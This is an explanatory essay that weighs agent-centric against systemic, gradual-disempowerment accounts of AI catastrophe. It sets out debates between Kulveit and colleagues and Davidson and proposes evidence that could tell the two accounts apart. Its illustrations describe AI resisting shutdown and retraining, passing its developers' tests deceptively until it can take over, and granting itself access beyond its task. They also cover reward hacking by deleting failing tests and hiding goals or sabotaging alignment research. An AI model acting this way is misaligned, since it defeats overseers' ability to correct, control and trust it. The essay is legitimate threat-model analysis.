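# Evidence That Would Discriminate Between Agent-Centric and Systemic Accounts of AI Catastrophe

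## Two accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Some researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover, but they disagree about how it would happen. On the agent-centric account, the catastrophe would come mainly from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and gain power to achieve them. On the systemic account, it would come mainly from incentives, competition and delegation across society, and could happen without any AI system seeking power. Delegation here means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person can still check and reverse the result. Several of the people who developed the systemic account accept that the agent-centric danger is real, so much of the dispute is about which poses the greater risk.

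### One scenario for each account

The agent-centric scenario begins with a very capable system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Suppose a company trains such a system and it ends up with a goal the company never wanted. The system can predict that its developers would retrain it if they found out, so it passes their tests and behaves helpfully while they can still switch it off. The company is pleased with the results and gives it more access. Once the system controls enough computers and money to resist correction, it stops cooperating, and nobody can take control back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) says that most discussion of AI risk has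 been about this kind of scenario and deliberate misuse by people.

Their own paper is about the other scenario. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, illustrated it with an invented firm, Hammer Co. A technology company starts selling robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply than people can, and that also run the business side. Hammer Co.'s chief executive likes the staff, has known their families for years, and would rather keep them on. But a competitor buys the machines, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and Hammer Co. has to follow or close. If the same thing happens in every trade, most people lose the income that gave them a say in what the economy produces. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight; a state that is funded by taxes on AI companies and fields robot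 soldiers needs them much less. By the end, people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state, although every machine has done roughly what its operator asked.

Arguments about both scenarios use a few technical terms. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator wants. An insurer might want its AI assistant to settle valid claims quickly, while the assistant pursues low payouts and talks customers out of claims they would win. Whether the assistant is misaligned depends on whose wishes are considered. If the insurer had also wanted low payouts, the assistant would be aligned with its operator, but the customers would be no better off. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task permits, as when an agent told to tidy one database grants itself administrator rights over the whole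 network. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a coding system told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail, which is a nuisance for the programmer but gives the system no lasting influence.

### How the distinction developed

The slow catastrophe and the AI catastrophe started out as separate ideas. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. A "crunch" leaves humans alive but permanently unable to develop further, and a "shriek" locks in a very narrow version of what an advanced civilisation might have been. The slow kind is the "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.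 Bostrom's definition of a whimper does not mention AI. He put badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, with the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out harms they call structural. One of their examples is the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, so the railways helped cause the war while working as their engineers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would have made much difference. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where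 it may be more useful to learn why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

They also showed how easy it is to miss the structural causes of an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

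*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow and a fast AI catastrophe, which it calls a whimper and a bang. In the slow one, machine learning makes people far better at getting whatever they can measure. Police forces drive down reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime. Companies raise profits, which eventually means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice the problems and fix the measures, but the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to manage, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

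The fast half of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and performing well is a good way for an influence-seeking system to gain influence. Such a system is therefore hard to distinguish in training from one that shares its makers' goals. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to stay useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. He thinks that failure would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

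The two halves nearly match the two accounts, but Christiano presents both as the result of failing at "intent alignment", roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He also sees no clear distinction between a system whose measure has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the measure.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasized structure more. In his story of a "production web", companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mostly with one another, too fast for banks or auditors to follow. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case for harm. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily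 to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are depleted. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and the ending is the same each time. He concludes that the pressure to produce drives the process, whichever company or machine carries out a given step. One could also describe the same events as the combined work of many agents who share the blame, and Critch thinks the two descriptions are compatible, as chemistry and biology are.

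In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh states the contrast as two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that abrupt, large-scale events could cause extinction or unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one superintelligent system or many ordinary ones), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular clusters of institutions) and how it develops (runaway acceleration or slow compounding).

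Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets and public order break down, and finally states go to war. "Accumulative" is a broader term than "systemic", because criminals and bioterrorists do much of the damage in her story, whereas the systemic account doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions.

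People now mostly discuss the systemic account in the form Kulveit and colleagues gave it. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They argue that these institutions have served people fairly well largely because they depended on human participation, and that competition will remove this dependence. They use "alignment" broadly, to mean the degree to which any system, including an economy, satisfies what humans want. A "misaligned economy" in their paper therefore need not contain any AI system that disobeys its operator.

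### Cause, speed and who ends up with power

By definition, the two accounts differ only in what causes the harm. People who compare them tend to confuse this with how fast the harm comes and who holds power afterwards. Speed is easy to mistake for the defining difference because the best-known agent-centric stories are sudden and the best-known systemic one has "gradual" in its name.

But the speed of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either account, because a takeover can be slow and a systemic collapse can be very quick. Christiano describes a takeover with no visible catastrophe, in which police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate over the years until one day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. The AI systems might have operated legally throughout. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each connect a system for detecting attacks to automatic, all-out retaliation.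 One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone, though none of the machines has goals of its own. Putting officers in charge of the launch does not help if they have instructions to retaliate and the system gives them false information. Critch does not deny that the war could be called an accident, but he considers the practice of deterring threats with threats an essential part of the cause. He also describes a high-speed version of the production web, in which automated trading organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories early in their second year.

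Power concentration, in which a few people keep control through AI and most people lose it, belongs to neither account. The worry is old. In a popular summary of Bostrom's four categories, Moore (2016) describes one kind of "shriek" as a regime in which a small group controls the first superintelligent computer and uses it to rule forever. Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate among economists has often focused on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to also consider that power may pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general.

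Early on, the two kinds of catastrophe could look alike. If wages fall as a share of income, the money may be going to shareholders who still decide how to spend it, or into an economy that humans no longer control, and wage figures alone don't show which. Evidence about agents is ambiguous in the same way, because an AI system that secretly works against its users may have acquired its own goal or may be following its owner's instructions.

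| Scenario | Cause of the harm | Speed | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence (Bostrom) | An AI system with a mistaken goal | Sudden | The AI system |
| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano) | AI systems that seek influence | Sudden after a long build-up, or slow and bloodless | AI systems |
| Production web (Critch) | Competitive pressure to produce | Years, or months in the fast version | Automated companies |
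| Flash war (Critch) | Mutual threats and a malfunction | Sudden | Nobody |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Competition that replaces people | Gradual | Institutions and AI systems that no longer depend on people |
| Permanent rule by a small group (Moore) | The choices of those who control the AI | Fast or slow | A few people |

### Why it matters which account is right

The two accounts lead to different priorities for research and governance. If the danger comes from the goals individual AI systems pursue, then researchers should learn to detect deception and unintended goals, and governments should tightly control the few organisations that build the most capable models. Kasirzadeh compares the governance this requires to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and a central body able to respond quickly. Under the systemic account, people could lose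 their influence even if every AI system passed its tests. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they call for ways to estimate how much influence people have already lost and to protect what remains. Critch would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators do.

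A government could do all of this, and both Critch and Kasirzadeh recommend combining the approaches. But money and political attention are limited, and each remedy does little against the other danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that when the cause is structural, changing one agent's behaviour may leave the risk almost unchanged; a single careful company would lose business to the others. Christiano thinks that if progress is fast enough, the failures he describes would happen inside one AI laboratory. Easing competition in the rest of the economy would do little to prevent them.

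The accounts also differ on whether the world can expect a useful warning. Vredenburgh, in a commentary on a paper about how humanity might survive powerful AI, likens Kasirzadeh's decisive risks to nuclear war and the accumulative ones to a financial crisis. She finds it plausible that a serious accident might rally the public behind a ban on dangerous AI if the risk is decisive, but less plausible for some accumulative risks. Before a financial crisis, a bank that runs short of cash can borrow from other banks, so its trouble does not lead to stricter rules. The system withstands shocks until reserves fall past a tipping point. She argues that in such cases someone has to monitor the whole system and test its resilience in advance, as central banks now do with stress tests.

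## Whether a systemic catastrophe requires misaligned AI

If every convincing story of a systemic catastrophe required AI systems that work against their operators, the systemic account would only describe how the agent-centric danger spreads. Making AI obedient would then deal with both kinds of catastrophe.

People can have influence without doing the work themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of the infrastructure they depend on. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost such influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They could meet this definition even if they were numerous, comfortable and held every official post.

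### Six claims about why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argue in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
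3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economy, culture and state affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If the failures add up, people become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

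The argument depends mostly on the claim about labour and thought. A police chief who wants to crush a protest needs officers willing to do it, and a factory owner who treats workers badly enough will lose them. Nobody designed most of these checks, and because people have never lived without them, it is hard to say how much they matter compared with votes and laws. States that live on oil revenue come closest to a test, since they need little from most of their citizens.

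Some critics question the premise that people have enough control over institutions today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 post, observes that the framework depends on institutions being aligned enough now for people to correct them, so a mistake about how aligned they are would affect every later step. David Manheim made a similar complaint in the discussion of *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025). He wrote that "disempowerment" implies people have control to lose, but nobody has defined that control. Even a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre. Another commenter thought a large enough majority could, if its members cared enough to get a law passed.

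Manheim's point could weaken or strengthen the argument for gradual disempowerment. If people have little control now, they have less to lose to AI. But if votes and laws give them so little control, much of their present good treatment may depend on their being useful, and automation would end that usefulness.

### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that competition could disempower most people but doubts that it could disempower everyone. He finds the story convincing only when it relies on misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people in charge. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved technical alignment, but he guesses that these are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

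Davidson reached that figure after a couple of days with the paper and called his notes very rough, so the number deserves little weight, and his specific objections are more useful. The figure is also a ratio. Someone who accepted it and put the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship at 20% would put the chance of all-human disempowerment with aligned AI at about 2%, which is still a lot for an existential catastrophe. One of the paper's authors replied that a risk needs only to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson added a qualification to his text.

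### Who would receive the income

If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but by default humans still own the companies and data centres. Davidson sees no reason why competition would change that. He says he could compete perfectly well by letting his AI systems work unsupervised to make as much money as possible, and keeping the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, people could quickly run more copies of them, and the copies would compete until each earned barely enough to rent the computers it ran on, with nothing left to save. A government could also tax their earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

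Kulveit answered that ownership and taxation both rest on the state. Property rights last only as long as a government enforces them, though people in Britain or America tend to think of them as very stable. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when property already depends entirely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors compared a worker, who can still earn a living if she loses her savings, with a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension. In a world without wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position.

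The pensioner comparison is a good answer, but it changes the argument so that the economy alone doesn't disempower anyone. People lose their income only if the state has already stopped protecting them.

The authors also doubt that ordinary people would own the right assets. During rapid technological change, a fund that tracks today's stock market could miss the companies that end up with most of the wealth. At the time of the exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter pointed out that legal limits on investing restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so these limits would help the humans who are allowed to invest. That supports Davidson's expectation that wealth will concentrate among fewer people.

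A more promising reply is that some AI-run firms would save and grow despite competition, as some companies do now. They might also make consumption hard to distinguish from investment. For example, a firm could buy more chips than its human customers have any use for, record the purchase as a business expense, and pay no tax on it. Davidson found this an interesting and distinctive way for an economy to shift towards the preferences of AI systems, although it seems to require AI systems that have such preferences.

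### Who would shape what people want

Davidson expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but he thinks people with money would still decide what succeeds. Some would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit objects that this treats people's wants as given, as economists usually do, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can change what consumers ask for. For example, he says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and through it what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people posting. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But people also own today's clickbait businesses, as one of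 Kulveit's co-authors noted, and those businesses still produce whatever gets the most clicks.

Some of the paper's critics think that people who defend human interests would be able to compete in this contest. One commenter said that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers on the aristocracy's side were as witty. AI would make it easy for everyone to produce witty writing. Even if groups friendly to human control paid for only 1% of the content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

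The exchange changed one part of Davidson's view. One author said that the most worrying possibility, ahead of poverty, was the spread of the idea that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition could push culture that way even while people kept their money. But he would describe the result as competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, and he wasn't sure how worried to be if the AI never sought power. So the cultural part of the argument does not depend on the economic part, which is weaker.

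### Whether the people in charge could lose power

Davidson counts only dozens of people who now run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies, and he finds it hard to see how they would all lose control if AI were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would tell them what was coming. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking a deal, which would make cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI systems competed, and come out later to take charge of what those systems had won.

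Kulveit thinks this misunderstands who controls large institutions even now. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the organisation more than directs it, because someone who neglects its interests tends to lose the job. He also doubts that formal office would continue to bring real power. Much of what the United Kingdom's government does is done in the name of the King, who decides almost none of it. Kulveit expects that the AI systems running a ministry or company would be aligned to the institution and its interests rather than to the people nominally at its head.

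Another commenter objected to the comparison with the King, arguing that monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and was deposed. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what happened to the others. If AI followed this pattern, it would conquer some countries and the rest would then surrender, which is close to the agent-centric account.

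Other explanations of the decline of kings involve less violence. Some aristocrats sincerely came to agree with the commoners whose books they read. Medieval lords had also needed kings to settle their disputes, and kings lost that role as they gathered more power for themselves. Still, the objection seems largely right. The British monarchy shows that an office can outlast its power, so Kulveit's end state is possible, but the monarchy's decline is poor evidence that the people at the top would lose power without a fight.

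It is also unclear how much truthful advisers would help. One of the paper's authors observed that leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another suggested that a leader might understand the warning and still accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for the AI taking over afterward. Rivals who refused such a bargain would fall behind in the meantime. Even when everyone would gain from cooperating, they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

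Following good advice can also lead people to lose control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI system that can only talk. Such a system gains control over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A developer may check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change once people start using the system. A president who has followed her AI adviser's recommendations for ten years, with good results, might not be able to tell when one of them is wrong. An honest adviser could warn her about this, but she would still have to decide to rely on it less.

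### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the process is gradual. He expects people to understand the problem better once it is under way, and to have more capable AI to help. He also argues that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. The argument for gradual disempowerment holds that failures in the economy, culture and state reinforce each other. Davidson asks why the three would not instead help each other work well, given that they start in fairly good condition.

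Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops a similar criticism from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her accumulative scenario, include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they believe is happening. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by such anticipation. In his account, resistance could redirect or reverse the adoption of AI, or start a major conflict.

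Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance* that resistance might fail because governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. Since people are slower than AI, officials delegate more to it and lose the skills they would need to take the work back. By the time the loss of control becomes a visible crisis, they may be unable to respond.

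Jedlička and Sahoo could both be right about the forces they describe. The outcome depends on whether public alarm grows faster than people's ability to act on it declines, and theory can't settle that. Theory does show that a steady decline into powerlessness is only one possibility, and that the case for waiting assumes people will still be able to act later.

### What "aligned" means

Some of the disagreement is about whose wishes an aligned system should follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows for developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Kulveit sets a modest standard in his reply to Davidson, counting a system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that meets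 this standard. If "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want on reflection, he would agree that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require misalignment or end in power concentration.

Suppose a tax authority hands its work to an AI system, which assesses returns, opens investigations, pays refunds and drafts new rules. The system never lies to its operators and would shut down if they told it to.

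If "aligned" means obeying the developer, an aligned system could still treat taxpayers badly. Suppose the developer wants the system to follow the customer's lawful instructions and avoid scandals, and the customer, a tax authority, asks it to recover more unpaid tax for each pound spent. The system then investigates people who can't afford an accountant, because they rarely appeal, and the developer doesn't object. If the developer is also one of the country's largest taxpayers, it might want the system to interpret the rules in the developer's favour, and an obedient system would do so.

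If "aligned" means serving the user, someone has to decide who the user is. Kulveit raised this problem about government AI in general. A tax AI loyal to the minister would give one politician control over everyone's tax affairs, a concentration of power that he expects both the state and its citizens would resist. One loyal to the tax authority would follow the authority's rules and targets, whoever was in office. Officials could overrule it, but they would usually make its decisions slower or worse and be blamed for it. After a few years they would approve whatever it recommended. By then most revenue might come from automated companies, and the authority would have little reason to answer letters from citizens who paid no tax. All of this would have happened without anyone disobeying an instruction. Kulveit points out that Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that have collected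 customs since about the thirteenth century. The monarchy has since lost the considerable control it once had over that money, including the power to spend it.

Davidson asks why the people in office would let this happen, since they could see it coming and change the system's goals, or tell it to pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting citizens. In the tax authority example, the minister could probably do so in the first year. By the tenth, she might not be able to if only the system still understood the tax code, or if other countries had become faster and richer by leaving such decisions to AI.

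A system that served humanity would warn the public about all of this, and it might refuse to apply a rule that left citizens without a say. If alignment means serving humanity, disempowerment does require misalignment, but mostly by definition, since a system that allowed it would have failed to serve humanity. The tax authority also has little reason to buy a system that criticises it in public and refuses instructions.

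Serving humanity might also conflict with leaving humanity in control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may give very little weight to preserving people's ability to overrule it. The authority's AI might correctly judge that its officials make mistakes that hurt taxpayers, and so give them fewer chances to intervene. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would consider the same outcome a loss.

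Even with much simpler software, whether a system counts as misaligned can depend on whose wishes are considered. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that scored applicants for risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the case as one in which the algorithm's apparent goal differed from the intended one. But the agency was under pressure to catch fraud, and the algorithm gave it the list of suspicious families it had asked for, so the algorithm could also count as aligned with the agency but misaligned with the parents. The affair also offers some support to Davidson, because people outside the agency could still hold it to account. Parents, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021.

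### Whether partly aligned AI would stay that way

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, so that it represents people's interests badly but does not seek power. He doubts this condition would last, because disempowerment takes years, and in that time companies could put millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these AIs are aligned enough to help, they will make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors will do even better alignment research. If they are so misaligned that they secretly sabotage the research, the danger is agent-centric.

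Davidson also describes an intermediate case. AI systems doing safety research might reward hack, doing whatever earns a good score in training without caring whether alignment improves. He thinks people would probably notice, because the systems would not try to hide it, but he admits that people might not manage to fix it.

The main reply is that people may not use aligned AI even if they know how to build it. One of the paper's authors expects safer systems to perform much worse, a drawback that researchers call the alignment tax. Companies that used the safer systems would lose business to companies that didn't, so misaligned AI would remain in use even after researchers had learned how to align it.

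How much this matters depends on how often developers must do the extra work of aligning their AI. Suppose companies A and B race to build the most powerful AI, the winner takes everything, and only B cares whether people stay in charge. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If both go at full speed, B wins half the time. If B stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only when it starts more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If that month's work succeeds half the time, people at B keep control in one case out of six.

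Those are bad odds, but B may need to spend the extra month only once. After that it has an AI system it can trust to align the next one, and the system can compete as hard as A's while leaving people to decide how to use the gains. If every new generation needs another month, B's chances fall towards zero. The same is true if people can stay in charge only by approving each decision, because A's systems will decide faster than B's managers can. Even then, B's defeat would leave the world with A's AI, which nobody had aligned, and some would attribute that to the agent-centric danger.

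### Davidson's partial concession

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the view he was criticising. In his first attempt, about twenty companies develop frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they spend some of their effort on worthless aims of their own. Businesses that use them anyway get ahead, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that AI deserves a share of the world's resources or ought to inherit the future. People also prefer AI systems that don't tell them what they are losing. Governments might want to agree to stop, but they can't check each other's AI without access to its training data and code, which they won't share. In the end, an owner gets a sliver of value from AI systems that divert more than 99% to something else.

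His second attempt assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI but choose not to, because customers and governments prefer to hear that they are doing well. Company staff come to believe their own claims that the AI is trustworthy. When a catastrophe approaches, no truthful AI is in wide use to warn anyone.

Davidson concluded that both stories were coherent. He found the second more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it was a small risk. AI systems have to be truthful wherever users can check their answers, and this truthfulness might carry over to questions that nobody can check. Companies could also use truthful models internally. He found cultural change on the scale of the first story unlikely, partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and older generations might not die in a world with advanced AI.

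Both sides accept that a systemic catastrophe doesn't require AI that seeks power. It is much less clear that such a catastrophe could disempower everyone, including the people who own and command the AI, if the AI served those people faithfully. Davidson has the stronger argument on this point for now, because the replies to him explain more convincingly how most people could lose power than how the last few would. His case is weaker if AI is faithful to institutions rather than to particular people, or if keeping it safe requires sacrifices that its owners won't keep making.

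### Five cruxes

Each of these questions has a factual answer, and the answer would change how likely the systemic account is compared with its rivals.

1. When a government or company no longer needs people's work or taxes, how much worse does it treat them, and how quickly? If it treats them about as well as before, the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues is wrong.
2. Does it cost a company or country much to keep people in control of its AI, and does the cost persist as AI improves? A cost that returns with every generation would favour the systemic account. A one-off cost would favour Davidson.
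3. When ministers, directors or shareholders try to overrule or withdraw an AI system that has run part of their institution for years, do they succeed? If they routinely do, formal office still brings real power, and the remaining danger is that only a few people hold such offices.
4. When AI advisers warn leaders that a profitable course will cost them control later, do the leaders change course and persuade their rivals to do the same?
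5. Can AI systems that are somewhat misaligned make real progress on alignment, including on faults that people can't easily check? If they can, partly aligned AI is a passing phase. If they fail because they are sabotaging the work, the agent-centric account becomes more likely, and if they fail without any sabotage, the systemic account does.

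## How to tell which observations favour which account

An observation supports one account over the other only if it is more probable when that account is right. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability under one account by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives no reason to prefer either account, however worrying it is.

The news that more firms use AI has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because we would expect it under either account. Carlsmith's scenario requires a company that gives its AI system more and more access, and Critch's production web requires firms that automate because their rivals have. People can easily think the adoption figures support their own view, because they tend to check whether a finding fits the account they already believe and not whether it also fits the other.

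To combine several observations, one starts with the odds between the two accounts and multiplies by each likelihood ratio in turn:

odds after = odds before × (probability if the agent-centric account is right ÷ probability if the systemic account is right)

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks the two accounts are equally likely, and over the next few years she observes three things.

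| Observation | Probability if agent-centric | Probability if systemic | Likelihood ratio | Odds, agent-centric to systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | | | | 1 to 1 |
| Misconduct by AI agents falls sharply while people delegate more to them | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| More firms adopt AI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agents pursue aims of their own after their task ends, and hide it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 to 3 |

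She gives the fall in misconduct a low probability under the agent-centric account because more capable agents with more access ought to cause more trouble. A fall is unsurprising under the systemic account, since developers want to sell reliable products and customers delegate more to agents that behave well. The hidden aims favour the agent-centric account, but she still gives them a probability of 0.1 under the systemic account because its supporters don't claim that every AI system will be free of faults. Odds of 5 to 3 mean a probability of about 63% for the agent-centric account.

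A colleague objects that misconduct would also appear to fall if agents had learned to conceal it. She agrees and raises the first probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The ratio for that observation becomes 5/6, the final odds become 25 to 6, and her probability for the agent-centric account rises to about 81%.

Her estimate has moved by 18 percentage points, although she has seen nothing new. Two people who agree on every incident in the record could still disagree this much just because one trusts the monitoring and the other doesn't.

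Her third observation also strengthens the colleague's objection, because agents that hide what they do after a task ends may hide other things. Strictly, she should use the probability of each observation given the account and everything else she has already seen, so she should have considered the two observations together from the start. She should also correct the probability of an apparent fall under the systemic account, since poor monitoring would make it more likely there too. If that probability rose from 0.6 to 0.7, her result would be about 78%.

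The figures of 63% and 81% are the agent-centric account's share, assuming one of the two accounts is right, not the probability of a catastrophe. If she thought the total risk from both was 5%, an 81% share would put the agent-centric part at about 4%. A real fall in misconduct might lower the total risk while raising the systemic share. That would be good news, and it would also change where to look for the remaining danger.

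### Ten candidate warning signs

The table below applies the same reasoning to possible observations over the coming years. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2, "moderate" means from 2 up to 5, and "strong" means 5 or more. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the strengths are rough judgements that readers may want to change.

| Observation | If the agent-centric account is right | If the systemic account is right | Update |
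|---|---|---|---|
| More firms use AI | Expected | Expected | None |
| Agents pursue aims of their own after their task ends, and hide it | Fairly likely | Unlikely | Strong, towards agent-centric |
| Outside testers find that a model can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown | Expected before a takeover | Likely as AI improves, whatever its goals | Weak, towards agent-centric |
| A proven method for detecting hidden goals finds none in the leading models | Unlikely | Likely | Strong, towards systemic |
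| Misconduct by agents falls sharply while delegation grows | Unlikely, unless agents conceal it | Likely | Moderate, towards systemic; close to none if concealment is plausible |
| An institution tries to withdraw an AI system, which does not resist, but fails because staff can no longer do the work | Possible | Expected in time | Moderate, towards systemic |
| Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business, and the gap persists as AI improves | Possible | Expected | Moderate, towards systemic |
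| States that need citizens' work and taxes less treat them worse | Possible | Expected | Moderate, towards systemic |
| Labour's share of income falls | Likely | Expected | Weak, towards systemic |
| Public opposition makes firms and governments take decisions back from AI | Possible | Unlikely once delegation is far advanced | Moderate, towards agent-centric |

The word "possible" appears several times because the agent-centric account makes no particular prediction about much of economic and political life. Suppose a state grows rich on taxes from data centres and neglects its schools. That is compatible with the agent-centric account, and plenty of states neglected their schools before AI. Such neglect favours the systemic account only to the extent that it would be rarer if Kulveit and colleagues were wrong about why institutions serve people. To judge that, a researcher would need to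 compare the state with similar ones that still depend on their citizens.

Some of these signs also fit power concentration. For example, a fall in labour's share of income slightly favours the systemic account over the agent-centric one, but may favour power concentration over both. A likelihood ratio that compares only the systemic and agent-centric accounts would not show this.

The last row comes from Jedlička's criticism that gradual scenarios leave out resistance and assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. If voters forced a welfare agency to return decisions to human caseworkers, and the agency managed it, one step in the systemic argument would look weaker. A reversal in the first year of a pilot project would be much weaker evidence than one after a decade.

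### Measures of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose statistics for tracking how much influence people have lost. The economic ones include labour's share of GDP, which they say has been around 60% in the United States for over a century, and AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital. They also include how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

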